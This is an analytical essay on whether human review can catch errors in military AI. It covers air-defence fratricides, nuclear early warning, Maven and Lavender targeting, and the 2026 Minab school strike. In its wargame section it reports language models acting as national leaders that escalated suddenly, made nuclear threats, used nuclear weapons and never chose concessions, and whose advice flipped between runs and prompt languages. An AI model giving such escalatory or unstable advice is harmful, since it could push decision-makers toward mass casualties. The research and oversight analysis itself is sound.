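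The flight lasted about seven minutes, and the captain had a little under four from the moment the aircraft first looked like a threat. That is more than ten times the 9 to 15 seconds that the captain of USS Mason described in the Red Sea. A few more minutes might have shown that the aircraft was not attacking, but they could also have produced more reports of a descending fighter, because the crew already had time to read the altitude correctly and kept reporting it wrongly. The captain needed someone to check the altitude without first hearing that the aircraft was an F-14. Kreps blames a lack of preparation for degraded conditions, and training for those conditions might have made such a check routine.

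### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot, a ground-based air-defence missile system, shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the incidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and continued because the organisation normally used the automated settings.

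In the Tornado case, the software classified the aircraft as an incoming radar-homing missile. The crew had no friendly signal from the aircraft, believed that they were the target, and had about a minute to respond. British investigators concluded that the crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had received little training in recognising false alarms. The investigators also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

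More time would therefore probably have saved the Tornado. The crew could not know this, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them. Knowing that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile would at least have given them a reason to use the rest of the minute they had.

In the April incident, by contrast, most later accounts say that the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the crew received an order to make the launchers ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, it then fired without a separate command. If that is right, extra time for approval would have changed nothing, because nobody was in a position to approve the shot. The people involved needed to know what their order would do in that mode. An armed force that requires human supervision must make sure its supervisors know which of their actions will start an attack.

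### Junior operators and headquarters reviewers

The five conditions are rarely all met in one place, so the person best able to check an output is sometimes at the front and sometimes at headquarters.

| Condition | Junior operator | Headquarters reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Often seconds | Often minutes or hours, less with a long queue |
| Independent information | A direct view of the scene, little wider context | Other intelligence and lawyers, but no direct view |
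| Knowledge of failures | Recent experience with one system in one place | Reports from many units, perhaps out of date |
| Authority to refuse | Can often hold fire, but rarely change the rules | Usually can reject a target |
| Penalty for refusing | Risk to the unit, and a superior's displeasure | Pressure to keep up the number of decisions |

A junior operator who can see that a supposed launcher is a tractor has the most valuable information in the chain. But a corporal needs more courage than a colonel to contradict a recommendation that a colonel's staff has already endorsed. Fatigue also matters more at the front. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that automatic cues did not improve detection even when participants were alert, and that fatigue made them more confident in their false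 alarms. So a tired operator may be more likely to insist on a wrong answer than to ask for help.

Headquarters can in principle offer calmer conditions. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that decision-support software will take over technical detail and leave people more time for choices such as whether an attack complies with the law of war. Senior officers do not seem to trust AI blindly. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. However, the survey measured attitudes, and a sceptical officer can still miss an error.

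The reviewer's main weakness is having to rely on what the system shows, like the commander in mosaic warfare who sees three plans out of thousands. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that ranking and narrowing information in this way constrains independent judgement. War on the Rocks distinguishes this from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. Scepticism can correct that mistake, but it cannot restore an option the software has left out.

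Even a senior reviewer may have few of the conditions for effective validation. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, describes a commander who receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI model at 2:47 in the morning, with a stated confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to give advice. An allied intelligence cell has spent sixteen hours building the file, but the commander has met none of its members and, despite having rank, staff and a lawyer, has almost no independent information.

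The article proposes that units write their own procedures for such moments. A second person would have to agree to strikes above a set level of risk. The legal officer would work through a short script that includes the question of whether the target is lawful on evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI". Staff would flag recommendations from a model that was recently updated or trained on data of unknown origin. The script is the most useful of these ideas because the commander needs evidence from outside the system to answer its question. A second person who looks at the same screen adds little. The article ends by reminding readers that they can say no, which suggests that some of them don't feel able to.

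Reviewers at headquarters also have to develop their skill. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that commanders develop judgement through repeated practice and lose it through repeated deference to software. If this is right, a force could appoint experienced reviewers today and find in fifteen years that their successors have never made such decisions unaided. The argument is plausible but rests mostly on theory. The paper proposes that military academies train officers to contest AI recommendations and to explain their own reasoning in writing.

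### Whether a human check can make results worse

Human validation can do more harm than good when the system is more accurate than the person. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases. A person catches half of these errors but also rejects 5 percent of the 980 correct outputs. The result is 10 wrong approvals and 49 wrong rejections, or 59 mistakes instead of 20. The Vincennes crew made this kind of mistake when they trusted their own belief over accurate altitude data. Kahn and colleagues warn that premature distrust of algorithms can be as harmful as excessive trust.

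Supporters of human checks can reply that, when the outputs are proposed strikes on buildings, a wrong strike is worse than a wrong rejection, because staff can look again at a rejected target the next day but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong house. Here the check is worthwhile if a wrong strike does at least 4.9 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, which seems easy to satisfy when civilians live in the building. The 2 percent error rate also comes from past tests. It could rise well above that if the enemy adopted new camouflage, and a force without human checks might not notice until it had struck the wrong targets.

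The reply works well for deliberate strikes but poorly for air defence, where there may be no second chance to stop a missile. Even there, a person can help decide when to switch the automatic mode on and off and what it may fire at. The case against a human check is therefore strongest for a fast, narrow task in which the system has a long record under similar conditions and a wrong refusal leads to deaths. Few of the targeting tools discussed so far have such a record.

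Kreps suggests a compromise based on the system's own confidence. High-confidence identifications could be acted on immediately, medium-confidence ones would go to a person, and low-confidence ones would require more information first. Reviewers could then spend their time on the doubtful cases. This works only if the system's confidence matches its accuracy, which an enemy has every reason to prevent. If the system labelled the tractor a launcher with 97 percent confidence, the officer who could have recognised it would not be asked to review the identification.

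## AI in national and nuclear decisions

The case for thinking that AI is easier to supervise at the strategic level is that governments make decisions about going to war rarely, often have weeks to debate them, and can consult intelligence analysts, lawyers, generals and ministers. These advantages can help a government catch an AI system's mistakes when it makes the final decision, but they are weaker for the AI outputs that feed into that decision. In nuclear early warning, a national leader may have only minutes.

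### Shaping a decision without taking it

*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI could enter decisions to use force. A system could act by itself, for instance by answering a cyberattack with a counterattack that amounts to starting a war. Or a decision-support system could inform leaders who still make the decision. Erskine and Miller call more direct use of AI in these decisions "imminent and inevitable", but accept that their argument is speculative. The evidence is better for decision support. Analysts already use AI on intelligence, and contractors have reportedly tested systems that predict an adversary's attacks, including attacks by the Taliban.

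Suppose a neighbouring state moves 40,000 troops to the border and calls it an exercise. The government's agencies collect 100,000 reports a day, and software passes 200 of them to analysts. If 20 reports matter and the filter wrongly rejects one in ten of those, analysts don't see two important reports. One of them might show that the troops have brought no blood supplies, which would suggest that the move is an exercise. An analyst who read 500 of the rejected reports at random would have about a 1 percent chance of finding either of the two.

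A second model then estimates a 70 percent chance of invasion within ten days. An officer can check the label "launcher" against a video, but a video cannot show whether another state intends to invade. If the government strikes first, nobody will learn whether the invasion would have happened. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) contrasts such forecasts with codes and ciphers, which have clearly failed if the enemy reads the messages and acts on them.

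Finally, software ranks the possible responses and puts a limited air strike first. The cabinet spends its meeting on the size of the strike and hardly discusses a private offer to the neighbour, which was ranked ninth. The ministers still make the decision, but the ranking has shaped their discussion. Vold, a contributor to the journal issue that Erskine and Miller introduce, is more hopeful and expects that limiting and prioritising options could help tired commanders think. That seems plausible if someone also reviews the options ranked low.

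### Few decisions, much time, many reviewers

Because wars are rare, supervisors have more time but less evidence of how reliable a system is. A drone unit that checks 1,000 identifications learns roughly how often its software is wrong. A system that gave bad advice in a quarter of crises would still have about a 6 percent chance of getting ten in a row right, and few governments have ten comparable crises to test it on. Müller and colleagues add that each decision to go to war typically involves a new enemy, so a model trained on the few past cases may learn the wrong lessons.

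Officials can have plenty of time and still miss a false premise. The United States and Britain publicly debated invading Iraq for months before they did so in 2003, and still went to war over weapons that Iraq did not have. AI played no part in that mistake, but an official with three weeks and no independent evidence is not much better able to spot a false premise than an officer with ten minutes and no video.

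The value of having many reviewers depends on whether they work independently. If five people each have a 30 percent chance of missing a false claim and judge it separately, all five will miss it about once in 400 cases. If they all read the same AI summary, and it omits the one fact that would expose the claim, their errors will coincide and the chance that all five miss it may be 30 percent or more. Secrecy also keeps outside experts out of these deliberations.

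The United States has 18 intelligence organisations. Erskine and Miller expect many of them to build their own AI systems, so a president may receive conflicting assessments in a crisis. They treat this mainly as a problem, but it could also be useful, because conflicting assessments show that at least one system is wrong. A single merged assessment would hide the disagreement.

### AI integrators

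Müller and colleagues argue that much depends on AI integrators, a group that research and official strategies usually overlook. Integrators fit a system into an organisation, and they include project managers, interface designers, lawyers and security specialists. They tell developers what a government needs and tell ministers what an output means and when to distrust it.

Integrators need to understand machine learning as well as the politics and law of war, a combination that many university curricula do not teach. Integrators also have very few users to learn from. A company can test two versions of a screen on thousands of customers, but a government may have one president and a handful of advisers, who could all be replaced after the next election.

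Rank is a more serious difficulty. An integrator who thinks a head of government is misreading the system has to contradict someone who can dismiss them, and may say nothing. Powerful users can also avoid integrators altogether. In 2025 senior American officials used Signal, a public messaging app, to discuss an attack in Yemen. The app's encryption worked, but they accidentally included a journalist because one official's phone had stored a wrong number.

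Müller and colleagues illustrate the role of integrators with a hypothetical government that wants to use a commercial language model in decisions about war. Integrators would first ask whether the government should use one at all. If it went ahead, they would log the model's inputs and outputs, require several people to verify its advice independently before an attack, and keep a central way to shut it down. They would also have to keep the system easy to use, because a minister who found it tiresome might use the free public version instead.

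These recommendations come from general principles for technical work and a hypothetical case, so they are weak evidence about how integrators fare inside governments. Some of the safeguards are also doubtful. For example, the paper suggests making the model justify its advice, but acknowledges that a model's explanation can differ from how it produced the answer. Independent verification is more promising because it does not rely on the model to reveal its own mistakes.

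### Nuclear warning times

Nuclear early warning is an exception to the idea that strategic decisions are slow. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents, and a missile from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15 minutes or less. The leader of the target country has only part of that time to decide. For illustration, if detection and assessment took five minutes, reaching and briefing the leader took another five, and sending the order and launching took ten, the leader would have ten of the 30 minutes. If a submarine missile arrived in 12 minutes, the same steps would finish eight minutes after it arrived, even if the leader decided instantly. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide.

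Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that American systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present the information. As in air defence, faster software would give the leader more time only if checking its output took less time than the software saved.

The deadline is also partly a matter of policy, because it applies only if a leader wants to launch before the incoming missiles land. A country with submarines that an attacker cannot find could wait, confirm that the attack was real and still retaliate. Erskine and Miller warn that AI outside the nuclear command system could weaken this option by helping an enemy find submarines and mobile launchers. A leader who feared that such a search might succeed would have a reason to launch early, even if the search would actually fail.

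Other nuclear uses of AI involve much less time pressure. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees opportunities in planning and in predicting when equipment needs maintenance, where staff have time to check the AI's recommendations.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when the satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very tense. Petrov had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

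Petrov doubted the warning because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and ground-based radar had not confirmed the launches. He therefore had some independent information and some knowledge of how the system might fail, although he later put his confidence at only about fifty-fifty. He could not order a launch, and his superiors might have questioned a report of an attack, so his choice did not by itself decide whether there would be a war.

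The case does not show that people always do this task better than machines. A modern classifier might have recognised the reflections and never raised the alarm. But a system that merged satellite and radar data into a single high-confidence warning could also have hidden the disagreement that made Petrov suspicious. Müller and colleagues worry that more automation will mean fewer such checks. A warning system that displays each sensor's result separately would at least let a duty officer check whether they agree.

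### What governments have promised

Almost nobody in government proposes to let AI decide on nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said in some form that humans will keep control of the decision: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The count, which excludes Israel and North Korea, is based on the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

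The wording of these promises varies. Britain, France and the United States pledged in 2022 to maintain human control. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). American planning guidance from the same year is broader and requires a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. A non-binding document that 61 states supported at a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul is similarly broad. According to *Nuclear command and control*, an online encyclopedia article, a senior American defence official said in February 2026 that the department's policy was still to keep a human in the loop.

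A promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons does not cover AI that only advises. The broader American wording covers advice, but an analyst who forwards an AI summary without checking it could still count as a human in the loop. The president alone can order a nuclear attack, and Erskine and Miller fear that this role could shrink to endorsing AI outputs that the president cannot audit. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds limited clarity about what states mean by "human control". Outsiders would also struggle to verify compliance, which is one reason Lin recommends that states impose limits on themselves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to review its systems with AI in mind.

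### Language models as national leaders

Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early test of AI in such decisions, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training act for invented countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes their simulation as a 14-day crisis with 27 preset options, from negotiating to starting a war. All five models were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Developers have long since replaced these models.

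*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer language models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

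At least one side made nuclear threats or gestures in every game, and in 95 percent of games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The King's College London announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied that percentage to threats. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents made its already extreme choices worse. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

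Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly through restraint, but won six of eight games with a deadline and used nuclear weapons in every one of them. A government that had tested it only in open-ended crises might have considered it a cautious adviser. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

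Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked models single questions instead of running games. They varied the countries and wording in 151 scenarios to produce 9,514 prompts. They tested models from the Claude, DeepSeek, ERNIE, Gemini, GLM, GPT, Llama and Qwen families, and each model answered every prompt five times. In crises, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

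These results look far milder than Payne's partly because they give the percentage of individual choices, not of whole games, that involved nuclear use. Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns, or about 31 choices for the two sides together. If each choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, a little under half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap is probably because models in Payne's games faced an opponent, could lose and sometimes ran out of time.

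The benchmark's most useful finding for human validation is that models often changed their answers when given the same prompt again. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asks once sees a single reasoned answer and cannot tell that the next might contradict it. Asking five times is a simple precaution, but consistent advice can still be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model in these crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

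The language a model reasons in can change its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. With an English prompt, the rate was 93 percent when the model was told to reason in English and 37 percent when it was told to reason in Japanese. Five other models recommended a launch most of the time in every language. The prompt never mentioned civilians, and launching guaranteed victory at no risk, so these rates are weak evidence of how likely models would be to recommend a launch in a real situation. The differences between languages matter more, because few officials would think of a translation setting as a decision about nuclear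 policy.

Simulations can therefore show that a particular model gives unstable advice, or advice that changes under a deadline, and a government can use them to reject a tool before relying on it. They don't measure how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons, because real leaders have allies, voters and families, and can ask for more information or invent an option that nobody listed. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', but Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had earlier compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

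Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already shape what human strategists discuss (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). The games did not test that influence, because no person had to accept or reject a model's advice. A closer test would give experienced officials some wrong AI advice in a simulated crisis, as Kahn and colleagues did with cadets and aircraft, and record how often the officials notice the errors.

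## AI in headquarters that select targets

A headquarters that selects targets for a campaign has many of the advantages a government has in checking AI outputs, but it makes far more decisions than a cabinet. US planners routinely handle hundreds of targets in each air operations cycle, according to *Beyond Targeting* (2026), a CSET study by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Centralising AI there can give reviewers better information, but it can also be a reason to employ very few of them.

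### How Maven Smart System handles a target

The best-known American system of this kind is Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) says that during the 2026 war against Iran, Maven ran Anthropic's language model Claude and helped staff generate and prioritise targets.

Work on a target can begin years before a strike. In RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official describes the usual process. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies satellite images, build databases of possible targets in Maven. Specialist analysts designate each building, with several layers of oversight. The entry may then go unreviewed until a commander considers a strike.

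During operations, a system like Maven combines such entries with sensor reports, new images, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units and sometimes social media posts. It links items that seem to concern the same object and shows each user the information their job requires. An officer who directs artillery might see a list of likely threats, a suggested sequence for attacking them and the units best placed to do it. Once a person approves a target, Maven sends the details and the order to fire directly to the artillery's command system.

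Staff no longer have to copy coordinates from one system to another. Copying was slow and caused mistakes, but it sometimes gave them a chance to notice a problem. A sergeant who retyped the location of a supposed rocket launcher had no duty to validate the target, but might have recognised the location as a farm. Because fewer people now handle each target, the approving officer's check matters more.

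That officer also needs legal and policy advice. Summers explains that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike can still divide a coalition or lose the help of local people who provide intelligence. No fixed rule settles these policy questions, so this part of the review probably suffers most when software proposes targets faster than advisers can discuss them.

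Summers argues that Western forces cannot keep their present standard of oversight while targeting at machine speed, and wants governments to agree now on which judgments must stay human. The premise is convincing only where a force has to work at that speed, and it rarely has to when the target is a building.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The evidence that Maven saves labour comes mainly from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. The corps began experimenting with Maven in August 2020, but the first test did not go especially well. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people there could do targeting work that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET analysed the change in 2024 with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The director of NGA reported 20,000 active Maven users in 2025, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licences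 for it.

The ratio compares how many staff two teams needed to produce similar output. It does not measure how many wrong targets either team approved. The teams also worked nineteen years apart, so better networks and ordinary software may explain some of the reduction in staff.

The effect on human validation depends heavily on what the other 1,980 people used to do. Suppose that a headquarters handles 200 targets a day, and that all but 20 of its original staff collected, formatted and forwarded information. If software replaced them, the 20 reviewers would still have ten targets each, and perhaps better information about them. But if 400 of the original staff regularly questioned targets as part of their work, the same cut would remove 95 percent of the people who might catch an error.

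A commander could also keep some of the staff saved to do more review. With 60 people instead of 20, the headquarters would have three times as many reviewers and still be 97 percent smaller than it was in 2003. Errors can still happen with a large staff, though. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, which both happened despite large staffs and rigorous procedures.

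### Ammunition and the 72-hour air tasking cycle

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco look for similar savings in other headquarters work, beginning with ammunition. Artillery units that fire faster run out of shells faster. The units' supply reports, which project needs up to 72 hours ahead, have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and planners coordinate deliveries by voice, email and chat. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose adding data on stocks, transport and route conditions to Maven, which already holds the planned targets. Software could then keep a draft ammunition order up to date for the commander to review and send.

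This is a good use of central AI because it does not change who makes the decision and gives the commander more current information. Mistakes are also easier to discover, because a battery that receives the wrong shells will report it the same day, though that may be too late if it needed the right ones sooner.

A more ambitious proposal concerns the air tasking cycle, in which an air headquarters turns a commander's guidance into a day of missions. The cycle takes 72 hours, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War, and its stages overlap.

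| Stage | Hours before the missions begin | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Set objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Not considered in the study |
| Develop and nominate targets | 60 to 36 | Replace separate spreadsheets and slides with one current list |
| Match targets with weapons, aircraft and crews | 48 to 18 | Show what is available and work out schedules |
| Write and distribute the orders | 18 to 12 | Draft long documents in the required format |

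A headquarters could shorten this cycle without reducing the time for reviewing targets. After the staff finish the target list, matching and scheduling take 18 hours and writing orders takes another six. If software cut those 24 hours to ten, the whole cycle would take 58 hours instead of 72, and the staff would still have a full day to develop and question the targets. A single list would help during that day too, because commands working from different versions of a spreadsheet can end up killing civilians or friendly troops.

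Neither tool exists yet, so these are estimates of what AI could do. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect the main obstacle to be access to data. Much of it is in slides and spreadsheets that units keep in their own formats.

A faster cycle would also create a new problem for reviewers. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, was repeatedly frustrated at waiting three or four days to strike targets that were already on the list but had suddenly become a priority. Better software could move dozens of these targets into the next day's missions, but someone would still have to check that each remained a military target. Entries that analysts approved years earlier may need that check more than new ones.

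### Lavender and Habsora in Gaza

In Gaza, Israel has used AI systems that propose far more targets than analysts could. Habsora (the Gospel) recommends places to bomb, while Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Press investigations cited in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) reported that Habsora's recommendations included the homes of junior operatives.

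Most public information about the review of these targets comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. The figure of 20 seconds per approval comes from an April 2024 report by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, in which officers said they used the time mainly to confirm that the person Lavender had marked was a man.

The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also says analysts must independently examine each target to confirm that it complies with the law and military directives. These statements concern the rules, whereas the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be partly true. Only records of how long officers spent on each person and which files they opened could settle the matter.

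If the officers' account is right, the check could have caught few errors. Küsters and Conradie cite the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey, who said around 90 percent of proposed targets were legitimate. At that rate, 1,000 proposals would include 100 errors. An officer spending 20 seconds on each could review all 1,000 in less than six hours, but checking only that each target was a man would not detect men who were wrongly selected. If five of the 100 people marked by mistake were women, the officer would catch at most those five and approve the other 95.

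Supporters of AI targeting argue that it can reduce civilian deaths by making attacks more precise. Küsters and Conradie find no evidence that this has happened so far, and argue that precise identification means little when volume, speed and institutional pressure leave no time for review. The argument is sound, but the harm caused by AI is hard to separate from the harm caused by other decisions. A commander who accepts many civilian deaths to kill one junior militant will cause those deaths even if the software identifies the militant correctly.

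### The strike on the Minab school

The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) refers to hundreds of strikes by the two countries that morning alone. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite news reports and statements from US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, as evidence that AI tools made its pace possible. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote on X that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but that AI could cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds.

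One of the buildings hit on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike, which reportedly killed more than 120 children.

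The school stood on the same block as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. A wall appears to have separated the two by 2016. An analysis by The Washington Post and outside experts, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the school had separate entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth, which is free to use, as early as 2017, nine years before the strike, so a reviewer who checked it would have had evidence that children might be there.

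Unnamed officials have told journalists that preliminary American findings trace the strike to old information. Two sources in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report published by KSL, said that Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the DIA. The weapon probably worked as intended. The UN mission concluded that American forces had targeted the school building itself, and rejected the idea that missiles aimed at the base had hit the school by accident, Anzalone reports in *UN Report* (2026).

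The reason nobody corrected the entry is less certain. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had not been a priority for DIA, which had concentrated on Iranian missiles and on countries such as China. Staff also had a great deal to review. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, planners had reportedly added hundreds of locations to the lists of possible targets in the weeks before the war, although it is unclear whether the school was one of them.

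The most serious allegation comes from three sources who told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to verify outdated intelligence again, and that people ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The sources believed that this contributed directly to the strike. Another official described years of failures and several layers of possible missteps, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. These accounts are anonymous, but they fit the same explanation, that an old entry stayed in the database and the last chance to correct it came when staff were preparing targets in a hurry.

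That hurry was probably avoidable. Suppose planners added 500 locations over three weeks and checking recent images of each took two hours. Six analysts working eight hours every day could have checked them all. The real numbers may have been much larger, and a commander may want to strike many places at once to surprise the enemy. But a building that had stood on the same block for years was not a fleeting target, so the shortage of time came mostly from the headquarters' schedule and staffing.

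American officials spoke of a mistake, but the UN mission found that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible" to verify that the school was a military objective, Lotz reports. It called the failure "beyond mere negligence" and found that the United States had acted recklessly, which in its view made the strike a war crime. The mission had asked to meet American officials and received no reply, so it had to judge the targeting process from outside.

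American officials have said little in public. Cooper told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, and President Trump said in June that "mistakes are made". Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, but officials then decided to examine the attack further. In July, lawmakers demanded the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October, the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). It does not appear to have released the report since.

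### What part AI played at Minab

Nobody has publicly established whether AI selected the school. The New York Times reported in March that American investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. According to the newspaper, Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

Küsters and Conradie consider it "increasingly certain" that Claude, working within Maven, identified the school as a target. Their evidence, a newsletter post and a Guardian article, does not support this much confidence. The article's headline, that AI "got the blame" but the truth was "far more worrying", suggests a different explanation.

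AI could have contributed in several ways, each requiring a different remedy. A model might have proposed the school as a target from new data, in which case developers would need to find out why. It might have moved an old entry up the target list without anyone checking how old it was. Or analysts may have chosen the building by hand years earlier, and Maven only stored their mistake and passed it on. The reports of outdated DIA data fit the last two possibilities better, but they do not rule out the first.

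AI may also have done harm even if it was never used on the school's entry. If software lets a headquarters prepare many more strikes for the first morning, but the number of people who check old entries stays the same, each entry gets less attention. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require figures on how many staff reviewed how many targets.

If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, people using the software went ahead despite them. The alerts need not have involved AI, since a simple rule can flag an image more than a few years old. They may also have been easy to dismiss. If 900 of 1,000 entries carried the same warning, it would have done little to distinguish the school from the other 899. A headquarters could address this by requiring someone to record the date of the latest image and what it showed before any target is sent for approval.

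The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Human Rights Watch and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio reported the witnesses' warning about human approval. The strike on the school in Minab gives that warning some support, because Cooper's assurance that people make the final decisions could be true even of that strike. Nobody appeared for the Pentagon, Palantir or Anthropic, so the hearing could not provide an official account of how anyone had reviewed the target.

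### What outsiders would need to know

Lawmakers can still ask for such an account. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) suggest what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. To judge whether human review was effective, an outsider would need to know at least how long reviewers spent on each target, what share of proposals they rejected, and who looked at the source data.

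The average review time per target could be misleading. If reviewers spend an hour on each of 100 difficult targets and 20 seconds on each of 900 others, the average is 6.3 minutes, which sounds tolerable even though most targets received only 20 seconds. The headquarters should therefore report how many targets reviewers spent less than a set time on, such as one minute or five minutes, and how long each target could have waited.

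The rejection rate means little without an estimate of how many proposals were wrong. Suppose reviewers rejected 20 of 1,000 proposals, or 2 percent. If an independent team then examined a random sample in depth and estimated that 10 percent of the proposals had been wrong, the reviewers could have caught at most 20 of about 100 errors. If the team estimated that only 2 percent had been wrong, the reviewers could have caught every error, but they could also have rejected 20 correct proposals and approved all the wrong ones. To tell which, the team would need to examine some of the rejected proposals too.

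The log should record whether the reviewer opened the original images, how old those images were and whether anyone dismissed a warning, because a name on an approval form does not show that the reviewer checked the source data.

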